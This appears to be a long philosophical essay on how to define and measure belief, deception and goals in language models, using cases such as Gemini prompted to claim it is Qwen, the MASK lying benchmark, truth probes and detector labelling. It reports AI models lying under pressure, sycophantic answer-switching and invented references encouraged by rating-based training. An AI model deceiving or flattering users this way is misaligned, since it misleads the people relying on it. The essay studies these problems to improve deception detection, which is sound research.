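Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describe a good test case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt (instructions from the operator, which users normally don't see) saying that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and it then answered questions about itself as Qwen. Suppose a user asks which model she is talking to, and Gemini says it is Qwen in order to keep her chatting. She believes the answer and keeps chatting because of it. Under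 Ward and colleagues' definition, whether Gemini deceived her then depends only on whether it believed it was Qwen.

### Acceptance

Ward and colleagues define belief by a behavioural test, acceptance. Let $D$ be the decision an agent actually makes, $D_{\phi}$ the decision it would make if it observed that $\phi$ was true, and $D_{\neg\phi}$ the decision it would make if it observed that $\phi$ was false. The agent believes $\phi$ if

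$$D = D_{\phi} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\phi} \neq D_{\neg\phi}$$

Without the second condition, people would count as believing everything that made no difference to what they did. Someone ordering coffee would order the same coffee whether she had observed that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or that it is odd, so she would count as believing both.

Gemini seems to meet both conditions. It talked as Qwen would, and it called itself Gemini again only when Smith and colleagues gave it convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or contrived prompts like those used to jailbreak models. If such evidence counts as observing that it isn't Qwen, then its answers depended on the proposition that it was Qwen, so it believed what it said and didn't deceive the user.

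When no decision depends on a proposition $\phi$, the agent counts as believing neither $\phi$ nor its negation. This satisfies the deception clause, which only requires that the sender not believe $\phi$. In Ward and colleagues' main example, an army defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this test it has no belief about its own strength, even after inspecting its troops. The verdict that a weak army deceives its enemy is still right, but the reason is odd, because the army meets the clause by having no belief about its strength rather than by believing it is weak.

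The same feature gives a wrong verdict about stubborn people. Suppose a doctor tells her patients that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis because she wants them to stop, and she would keep saying it whatever she observed. Most of us would say she believes it too firmly. If nothing else she does depends on the claim, the acceptance test implies that she doesn't believe it at all, so she counts as deceiving the patients who stop.

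A committed liar also says the same thing whatever the truth is. With people, we can tell the two apart by their other decisions, such as whether the doctor cracks her own knuckles. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only converses has no clear distinction between acting and speaking, so there may be no other decision to examine. A model that also edits files or places orders gives investigators more decisions to examine.

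In practice, experimenters usually let a language model "observe" something by adding a sentence to its prompt, but the model may treat the sentence as more than information, as GPT-4 apparently did when told that its user already knew how to make C-4.

### Representations inside the network

Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a language model can't be paid and might not care about money anyway. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, something in the network that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output.

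The usual tool is a probe, a small separate classifier. It receives the network's internal activations while the network processes a sentence, but not the sentence itself, and learns to predict from them whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling what a probe finds a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer;
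- coherence: they respect logic, and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning;
- uniformity: the same decoding method works across different subjects;
- use: the model relies on the representation to decide what to output.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it has learned to track truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on simple factual sentences, none of which contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing achieves. A probe may instead have learned one of the many other properties that coincide with truth on any list of settled facts, such as being easy to verify online.

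A network processes text in a series of layers, and newer work suggests that part of the negation problem came from probing the wrong ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on affirmative sentences are almost perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer on, but that in layers 4 to 10 they get the negated versions almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, they handle both.

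The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But nearly all of these probes failed on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on every kind of data together did well on all of them, so some directions in the network's activations track all the labels.

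The sycophantic lies may not have been lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, and who preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they labelled the new answer a lie. But the model might have switched because it came to believe the user's answer, not to flatter the user. In that case, a good truth probe should classify the new answer as sincere and score near 0.5, as these probes did. However, a probe trained on the sycophancy data itself scored above 0.95, and Ying and colleagues conclude that chat models represent when they are being sycophantic. That probe could instead have learned to detect whether the model was deferring to someone.

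The standard of use is harder to meet when a representation must also be uniform across subjects. Researchers can test for use by pushing a model's activations along a supposed truth direction and checking whether its answers change. Ying and colleagues found that pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore not rely on the direction that works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no representation meets their standards, attributing beliefs to language models will be much less helpful.

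They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to estimate a related property, how firmly a model still holds a belief when given another statement that it doesn't reject. Across 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, but 0.71 for what medicines treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A lie detector that depends on knowing what a model believes would therefore be more reliable for geography than for medicine.

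None of these studies tested Gemini's claim to be Qwen. A probe might classify the claim as true in that conversation and false in another, so the verdict would depend on which conversation the researcher examined. Probes also transfer to facts about invented worlds, so a probe could correctly classify a character's statement as false within a story. That result would not show that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

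### Answers given without pressure

A simpler approach is to question the model when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is not under pressure, provided its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from this belief and the model makes it to get someone to accept it as true.

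Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples contains a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The procedure has these steps:

1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it says.
2. Ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions add two indirect questions.
3. Have another language model work out which version of the proposition each answer supports.
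4. Count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent belief.

If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief and therefore as not lying. Evasive answers don't count as lies either.

Of the models in the main results, all from 2025 or earlier, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27%. GPT-4o lied in about 45%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

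The second correlation is hard to interpret because larger models also pass the consistency checks more often. Suppose two models lie half the time when they have a consistent belief. If one has consistent beliefs on 90% of the propositions and the other on 60%, their overall lie rates are 45% and 30%, so the model with fewer consistent beliefs looks more honest. When Ren and colleagues study why some models lie more than others, they exclude examples without consistent beliefs, which gives a better comparison of honesty.

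Human labels for 150 examples agreed with the automated pipeline's labels 86.4% of the time. GPT-4o was also asked afterwards, with a prompt meant to take it out of its role, whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the pipeline's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the claim that the model could tell its statement was false. It is weaker evidence of lying, because a speaker who was only playing a role would also say afterwards that the statement was false.

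Under this account, Gemini lied about being Qwen, because without the system prompt it says it is Gemini. This verdict assumes that a belief carries over from one conversation to another, but Smith and colleagues argue that the system prompt changed the belief. Ren and colleagues knew that a prompt could do this and avoided prompts that claim to offer new evidence. In some of their examples, though, the prompt itself supplies the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, notes that these examples include no questions to elicit beliefs. For these examples, the benchmark assumes that the model believes its prompt.

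Beliefs can also change during a long conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's beliefs shifted a lot after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to gradual shifts as it read and did research. The models' statements and actions often shifted separately, so a neutral question and an acceptance test could give different answers about the same model at the same point in a conversation.

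### Whose belief it is

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. This view doesn't require the system to represent the belief in any particular way. For example, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, and an opponent may do well to expect them, even if each one comes out of a general search and nothing in the program stands for "discovered attack". A program's beliefs could also have nothing inside the program that stands for them, in which case a probe wouldn't find them.

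The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has suggested describing chatbots as playing characters. Combined with Dennett's view, this means a belief that helps us predict a conversation may belong to a character and not to the model. For example, one of the benchmark's prompts casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini's reply assured him that they were and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The agent is lying to the President, but it isn't obvious that Gemini was lying to anybody.

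Smith and colleagues have some evidence that Gemini treated this as fiction. They asked models how likely they would be to see the benchmark's prompts in ordinary use, and most found them much less plausible than a control set written by real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the benchmark's prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have prompted this suspicion. After a follow-up message saying it could stop role-playing, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

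The same follow-up didn't usually work when the system prompt said "You are Qwen", but it did when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". So "I am Qwen" seems to express a belief in the first conversation and to be a performance in the second. Smith and colleagues think it unlikely that Gemini was just stubbornly following its system prompt, because the instruction to pretend didn't have the same effect.

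The table gives what Gemini believes in each case. A dagger marks a result that follows from the account but isn't stated in any of the papers.

| Case | Acceptance | Answers without pressure | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that it is Qwen | That it is Qwen† | That it is Gemini† | That it is Qwen |
| Told to pretend to be Qwen | Neither, if it would keep pretending once it observed the truth† | That it is Gemini† | That it is Gemini† |
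| Cast as the guard | Neither, if it would say the same about documents that were safe† | That its assurance is false | That the scene is probably fiction |

In the first row, Gemini either deceived the user or made an honest mistake, depending on which account of belief we use, even though everyone can agree on the prompt, the answer and the effect on the user.

### Whether language models have beliefs at all

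Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a model's beliefs at all. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does at a fundamental level is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet we track the truth about many things because it helps us do that. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps to predict text.

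Smith and colleagues make a more limited objection. We can infer a dog's beliefs from its behavior because we know roughly what dogs want. We know much less about what language models want, if they want anything, so one action may fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues therefore consider confident claims about models' beliefs premature in many of the settings researchers use, but they don't conclude that models have no beliefs.

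*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the main philosophical theories already imply that some language agents have beliefs. These agents are programs that combine a language model with components such as a memory and a planner. According to functionalism, a belief is whatever plays the right role in a system, for instance by combining with desires to produce action. A language agent's stored sentences can play that role, and its "language of thought" is English. The paper concedes that people who tie belief closely to human psychology may disagree. Its argument also applies much better to an agent that writes "the flat is damp" in its notes and then tells a buyer it is dry than to a chatbot that produces one reply.

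The best experimental reply so far comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models to decide whether patients needed a test for kidney disease, to judge whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and to predict the results of social science experiments. In each area, they took 500 cases and asked about each in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, choices with stated costs, and bets. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number per case, the degree of belief $z$. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

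$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $a_j$ is the answer to prompt $j$, and the logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each prompt has its own threshold and sensitivity, given by $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, but the belief has to be the same for every prompt. If a model's answers depended mostly on the wording of the question, no single number would predict them well.

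Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for a model's belief from some of its answers. For the most capable models, they could use that number to rank the other answers correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons. Predictions for the best models stayed accurate on a subject or a framing of the decision that hadn't been used for fitting. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The probabilities that capable models stated were fairly good measurements of the inferred belief, which gives some support for simply asking a model what it believes.

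This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict their behavior, which is what Dennett's view requires. But the models had no reason to mislead anyone in these tasks. Even in Werewolf, they played someone other than the werewolf. Consistent beliefs in a neutral setting don't show what happens to those beliefs when a model has a reason to say something else, or when its system prompt gives it a new identity.

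Smolin and Wilder also studied whether beliefs belong to a model as a whole or to a particular run of it. They let a model reason for a while, split the run into several copies, and asked each copy separately what it believed. The beliefs had changed enough during the reasoning that it sometimes made sense to attribute them to the individual run rather than to the model as a whole. This suggests that "What does Gemini believe?" may be too broad a question, since the answer may depend on the particular conversation with the user.

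### Definitions without the sender's belief

Abdulhai and colleagues and Park and colleagues try to define deception without mentioning what the sender believes. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, says its definition doesn't presuppose mental states, but the definition's last clause refers to one, the sender's belief. Comparing the receiver's belief with the facts instead would remove that reference.

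A definition like this is much easier to test. An auditor needs to know the facts, what users came to believe, and who gained from it. She doesn't have to choose between a probe and an interview, and she can apply the definition to a recommender that nobody thinks has beliefs about banks. In the Qwen case, the user believed something false and stayed in the conversation because of it, so the answer counts as deceptive if her staying benefits the system. Whether Gemini was sincere doesn't matter. This fits the user's complaint quite well, though she might direct it at whoever wrote the system prompt.

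When a definition of deception leaves out belief, it is hard to tell deceiving someone from being wrong. For example, language models sometimes invent references. The survey *AI Deception* counts these inventions as deception when they pass the three tests it also uses to tell deception from indifference to the truth, but not when they come from gaps in the model's information, even if they happen to impress users.

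Training can turn the first kind of error into the second. If developers train a model on users' ratings, and users like answers with impressive references, the model will invent more of them. These inventions will pass all three tests because they will be frequent where they raise ratings, persistent and influential. Yet the model may be no better than before at distinguishing real references from invented ones. Developers who call this deception can conclude that their reward is partly to blame, but not whether the model has information it isn't using, in which case better incentives might be enough, or lacks the information, in which case it may need access to a library. They still have to find out what the model believes, even though their definition of deception no longer mentions belief.

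### An unsettled input

The disagreement about whether Gemini was deceptive is mostly about what it believed. People who use Ward and colleagues' definition would agree that Gemini made an honest mistake if they all thought it believed it was Qwen, and that the definition's belief clause was met if they all thought it knew it was Gemini. Uncertainty about belief would affect any concept that depends on it, such as lying, promising or being surprised, so it gives little reason to think that the concept of deception in particular is confused.

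Better measurements of belief wouldn't settle everything, though. Philosophers already disagree about the careless seller, who has no idea whether the flat is dry. Such cases are fairly unusual among people, but they will be common among machines if models often have no belief, judged by acceptance or the consistency checks. Many verdicts will then depend on whether a deceiver must think his claim false or merely not think it true. Role-play raises the separate question of who the sender is. Even if we knew everything that Gemini and the guard believe, we would still have to decide whether a character's lie makes the model a deceiver.

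### Labelling examples for a deception detector

Engineers who want to build a deception detector need examples labelled "deceptive" and "honest" to test it on, so they can't wait for philosophers to agree. Smith and colleagues argue that the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to progress.

Mislabelled examples can make a worse detector score higher. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 answers labelled as lies, of which 60 are real attempts to mislead and 40 are false statements written as part of a story. A detector that catches 90% of the real attempts and ignores fiction scores 54 out of 100. A detector that catches 90% of all statements the model represents as false, including those in fiction, scores 90. A laboratory would choose the second detector, which would then raise false alarms when users asked for a villain's dialogue.

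Something like this can happen during training too. Ying and colleagues made a dataset in which the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods, well below guessing, possibly because it had partly learned to treat falsehood as honesty.

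An answer that looks like a clear lie may not be one. In an early version of another benchmark, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. A wrong answer from a model that knows the right one looks like a lie told to prevent a disaster. But when Smith and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which would undermine any deception. They suggest that the wrong letter was an attempt to refuse while still following the format instruction, though it may have been a poor attempt to deceive.

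The benchmark's labels can also miss deception. In one example from MASK, a church knows that it has rodents, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any. The model admitted that they were, so its answer was labeled honest, even though it also invented reassuring details, including that the problem was confined to areas away from the sanctuary. Smith and colleagues found that a language model reading the whole transcript often disagreed with the benchmark's labels. They note that such disagreements matter less for comparing how often different models lie, which is what Ren and colleagues built the benchmark for.

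Changing what a detector looks for, or how the model is trained, doesn't remove the need to establish what the model believes. A detector for statements that the model knows to be false doesn't require evidence of intent, but it still requires evidence of belief. Researchers can also train a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe a chosen falsehood. They then have to check whether the model believes it, using the same methods as for any other belief, and Smith and colleagues cite work in which the training sometimes failed to produce the belief.

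Researchers can use games to test a lie detector without labelling each statement. In a game that rewards bluffing, two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them gets the detector and starts to win more often, it must be giving that player useful information. Smith and colleagues warn that the detector may have learned only how the game works rather than how to spot lies. In Werewolf, for example, a detector that only identified the werewolf would do well, because the werewolf has the most reason to lie.

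The safest core for a labelled test set would be examples on which the different accounts of belief agree. In these examples, the model would say one thing when asked neutrally, act on it when it had something to gain, and tell a user the opposite, all in a situation it treated as real. Borderline cases, such as Gemini's claim to be Qwen, could go in a separate set, with the assumed account of belief noted in each label.

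Agreement will be easiest to establish when the model writes out its plan to mislead someone before it answers. Smith and colleagues accept that such examples are usually easy to label, but a detector could pass a test made of them simply by noticing the written plan. We would then not know whether the detector worked on a model that deceived people without writing out its plan.

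## Proofs and arguments that behaviour does not fix a system's goals

Any behaviour is optimal for some goal. If a reward function gives 1 each time a system does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, that policy is optimal, even if the system is a broken thermostat. A reward that is the same for every outcome also makes the policy optimal, because no policy can then do better than any other. Abel and colleagues trace this second construction to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour.

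McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version of this result that covers beliefs as well as goals. Their theorist knows a system's policy, meaning how it would respond to every sequence of inputs. The theorist may attribute to the system any combination of a goal and beliefs about its surroundings under which that policy gives the best chance of success. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and most have many. Some interpretations make a single policy the best, but with unlimited memory that policy is always deterministic. So if a system acts randomly, like a mouse that chooses by flipping a coin, every interpretation that fits it fits other policies equally well.

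Definitions of goal-directedness need some way to exclude the trivial goals. MacDermott and colleagues define utility on a variable that the decision affects, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, instead of on the decision itself. A constant reward scores zero on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), because it predicts nothing. Excluding the system's own actions only partly works, because actions affect other variables. A mouse that always turns left ends up on the left, so the goal "be on the left" can replace "turn left".

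Orseau and colleagues penalise complicated utility functions. The penalty is heavy for the goal "do exactly what this network does", because stating that goal takes as long as describing the network. This is a good answer to goals like this if we assume that the system pursues its goal fairly competently.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because they are interested in humans, who often act against their own interests. To explain what someone does, we then need both a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ fits her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

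Consider the woman who read the false headline about her bank and paid a penalty to withdraw her savings. Most of us would say that she wanted to keep her money and that the headline led her into a bad decision. But three strange explanations also fit everything she does:

- She is rational, and her only reward is for doing exactly what she does.
- She always picks the worst option available, and she hates doing exactly what she does.
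- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs the same policy whatever the reward is.

The planner in the last explanation works with any reward function. So if we assume nothing about planners, her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Whatever an assistant does to serve her unknown reward, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

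One might hope that simplicity would exclude the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and argue as follows:

1. Every pair that fits contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short program can build each of the three strange pairs from the policy.
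3. The strange pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Any pair $(p, R)$ has a twin $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ does with each reward what $p$ would do with its opposite. The twin gives the same policy and is only two minus signs longer.
5. The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the strange ones.

They prove the first four steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. But someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation as a single digit, and there is no agreed way to decide which languages are reasonable.

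They argue for the fifth step without proving it. A sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to include judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person over time.

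The fourth step is the most troubling for anybody who wants to build a helpful machine. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, calls such preferences "prediction-identical" and compares them with two physical theories that no data could separate. It doesn't matter which of those theories a physicist uses, but an assistant meant to give the woman what she wants would protect her savings under one explanation and get rid of them under the other.

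The choice also affects whether anyone can manipulate her. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their reward very badly. If she is rewarded only for doing whatever she does, her behaviour always serves her reward perfectly, so by this definition nobody could manipulate her.

They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which no amount of observation can supply. People must already share some, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. It is less clear what to assume about a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares the obvious guess, that the model's goal is to reduce its training loss, to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which isn't something animals think about.

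MEG does not distinguish the twins either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, including a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. Giving negative scores to systems that do worse than chance would separate the twins, but only by assuming that a goal-directed system usually gets what it wants. This assumption seems harmless for a recommender. A rational system that wants clicks and an irrational one that wants to avoid them would show everyone the same headlines, so an engineer loses nothing by choosing the first description.

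The theorem's implications for the concept of a goal depend on how we define a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the woman has a true reward that we can't observe, and someone who thinks goals are structures inside a system can agree. But on Dennett's view, two explanations that always make the same predictions are equally correct unless we add something to the definition, such as a preference for treating systems as competent.

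### Predicting choices in new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from much stronger assumptions. Their system has a causal model of the world and always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. An observer can see its utility. The model is also "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts each action's effects in the conditions where the observer has watched the system. The observer doesn't know the rest of the model, which matters when conditions change.

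In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Of the original patients, 40% have high blood pressure. Among them, A works for half and B works for everyone. Among the other patients, each treatment works for a third. Doctors then want to use the system for people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the high level. B looks like the obvious choice, but nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with high blood pressure. Two models fit all the observations:

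| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose B, and a system with the second will choose A. The system's behaviour so far doesn't show which model it has, even though we know its goals exactly.

The observations still rule out some possibilities. After the change, B must work for at least the 40% of people it was already known to help, and might work for everyone. A must work for at least 20% and at most 80%. So the system could believe anything from B being 40 percentage points worse to B being 80 points better. In general, for a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ and no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out action $d^*$ if some other action $d$ satisfies

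$$P_d(Y=1, z) > P_{d^*}(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the value that the change imposes, which is high blood pressure in the example. The left side is the worst case for $d$ and the right side is the best case for $d^*$. With the example's success rates, the observer could be sure that the system would choose B if more than two thirds of the original patients had high blood pressure. Predictions are therefore safest when the new conditions were already common before the change.

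Watching the system in more environments narrows the range further. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any action.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned its own notion of health instead of the one that doctors measure. If the system agrees at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, it could believe that B is up to 64 points worse, instead of 40. If we assume nothing about how its notion relates to the measured one, we can't rule out any future choice from its behaviour. The method therefore works only if we know at least roughly what the system is trying to achieve.

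They also ask how much harm the system believes it is doing, compared with a default action $d_0$. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the share of people who would do well under the default but do badly under the chosen action. It follows from this definition that the believed harm $\Omega$ lies within these limits:

$$\max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[Y_{d_0}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_d]\} \;\le\; \Omega \;\le\; \min\{\mathbb{E}[Y_{d_0}],\ 1 - \mathbb{E}[Y_d]\}$$

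(The printed theorem has different limits, which are correct for the share of people who would do well under both actions. If both actions cured everyone, it would put the harm at 100%.)

For the two treatments with an 80% survival rate, these limits are 0 and 20%, the same limits that trial data put on the actual harm. The system's choices therefore don't show whether it believes it kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. This is a difficulty for definitions of oblique intent, which depend on what an agent foresees.

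An observer can infer even less about fairness from a system's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if, according to the system's own model, the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour limits the difference between these two outcomes only to a range that always includes zero and is as wide as the gap between the best and worst outcomes. An observer can therefore never show that the system believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly fair.

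### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency is relative to a reference frame. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts to its inputs. They then argue that each of these properties depends on a further choice.

Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the first. Depending on what she is doing, the stick may be part of her or part of her surroundings. Similarly, we could draw an artificial agent's boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal for it.

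In a causal model, whether something is the source of its action depends on the choice of variables, although a bird flapping its wings seems to be the source and a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and we need some principle to rule this out, such as simplicity or Dennett's appeal to usefulness. Whether a fixed policy adapts depends on which changes we count, because its outputs vary with its inputs but its rule never changes.

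Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is possible. They themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain, which would make some frames better than others. The first choice, where to draw the boundary, also seems different from the rest, because it only specifies which system we are talking about. They anticipate this objection and reply that their argument would still hold without that step.

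Even if agency is relative, it can still be a clear concept, as velocity is. A passenger asleep on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving relative to her seat. Once we name a frame, she has one velocity, and a simple rule converts it into her velocity in any other frame. Some quantities are also the same in every frame, such as how fast two trains are approaching each other.

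Goal-directedness has some of these features. Once we choose a definition and a frame, there is one answer. For example, the rock in the pipe has an exact MEG once we say what sizes it could have had. Some verdicts hold in many frames: a mouse that flips a coin has a MEG of zero whatever goal we try. But no rule converts the verdict on a thermostat into one on the thermostat together with its designers, so we have to run the test again. Until somebody defines frames precisely, "relative to a frame" is mostly a name for the choices that people disagree about.

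The relativity of goals would be evidence of confusion if people also insisted that a system's goals don't depend on how anyone describes it. Even then, a small change to the concept might be enough. People used to assume that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, and physicists discovered that this depends on the frame of reference. We still say that two things happened at the same time, because at everyday speeds the differences between frames are too small to matter. We may be able to keep talking about goals for a similar reason, since sensible ways of describing a system seem to give much more consistent answers about the goals of people and Go programs than about those of rocks.

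### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further than Abel and colleagues. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as trying to get it. They say this makes an agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score that any behaviour could get there. This isn't a good reply, because every behaviour gets that score, so getting it isn't evidence that the agent has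 the goal.

A better objection from this case is that MEG misses the goal a mouse seems to be pursuing when it searches every corner for cheese that isn't there, because MEG uses the real effects of the mouse's actions. McGregor and colleagues can describe this mouse, since their theorist may attribute to it the belief that the grid contains cheese.

In another case, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG is zero here because every policy has the same utility. The most random policy with that utility is a coin flip, so the goal predicts the mouse no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how we model the situation, because the mouse's moves could lead to different states with the same utility, but MEG is zero in that model too.

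Their point about detail is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. If cheese is the only food in the grid, "cheese" and "food" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well. An experimenter can answer many of these questions by swapping the cheese for another piece or for bread. But we can always add another detail that nobody has tested, so claims about goals should name the alternative, as in "cheese rather than bread". There can still be a fact about whether the mouse prefers cheese to bread.

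They also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. They call the measurement intractable because solving such games exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but something can be well defined and still be too hard to compute, just as a shortest route through a thousand towns exists even if nobody can find it.

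On this argument, looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, so what we learn from one may not carry over to the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow may contain no representation of cheese.

To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of random points, but the clouds were in different places in each task. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and neither did a non-linear version. They conclude that networks don't directly encode their goals.

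They acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job, and this seems the more likely explanation. A network's weights determine everything it does, so anyone who has them can run the network on points from both tasks. If it separates only one pair of clouds, the weights contained the answer and the classifiers failed to find it. If it separates both, training it on one task rather than the other made little difference to what it can do. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points has a goal in the sense that matters for safety.

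Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is milder than their title. They are open to using the measures as heuristics if people state the assumptions, and they don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided. They would prefer to simulate many interacting agents and look for features such as persistence, without attributing mental states. This approach still needs a frame, because somebody has to choose the simulated world and decide what counts as persistence.

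### What interventions and internals can add

If we know how an agent plans, experiments can reveal a lot about its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can choose the agent's environments can remove the ambiguity left by watching it in only one. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that also benefit from keeping their choices somewhat random. They prove that an observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments or with two different rates of discounting the future.

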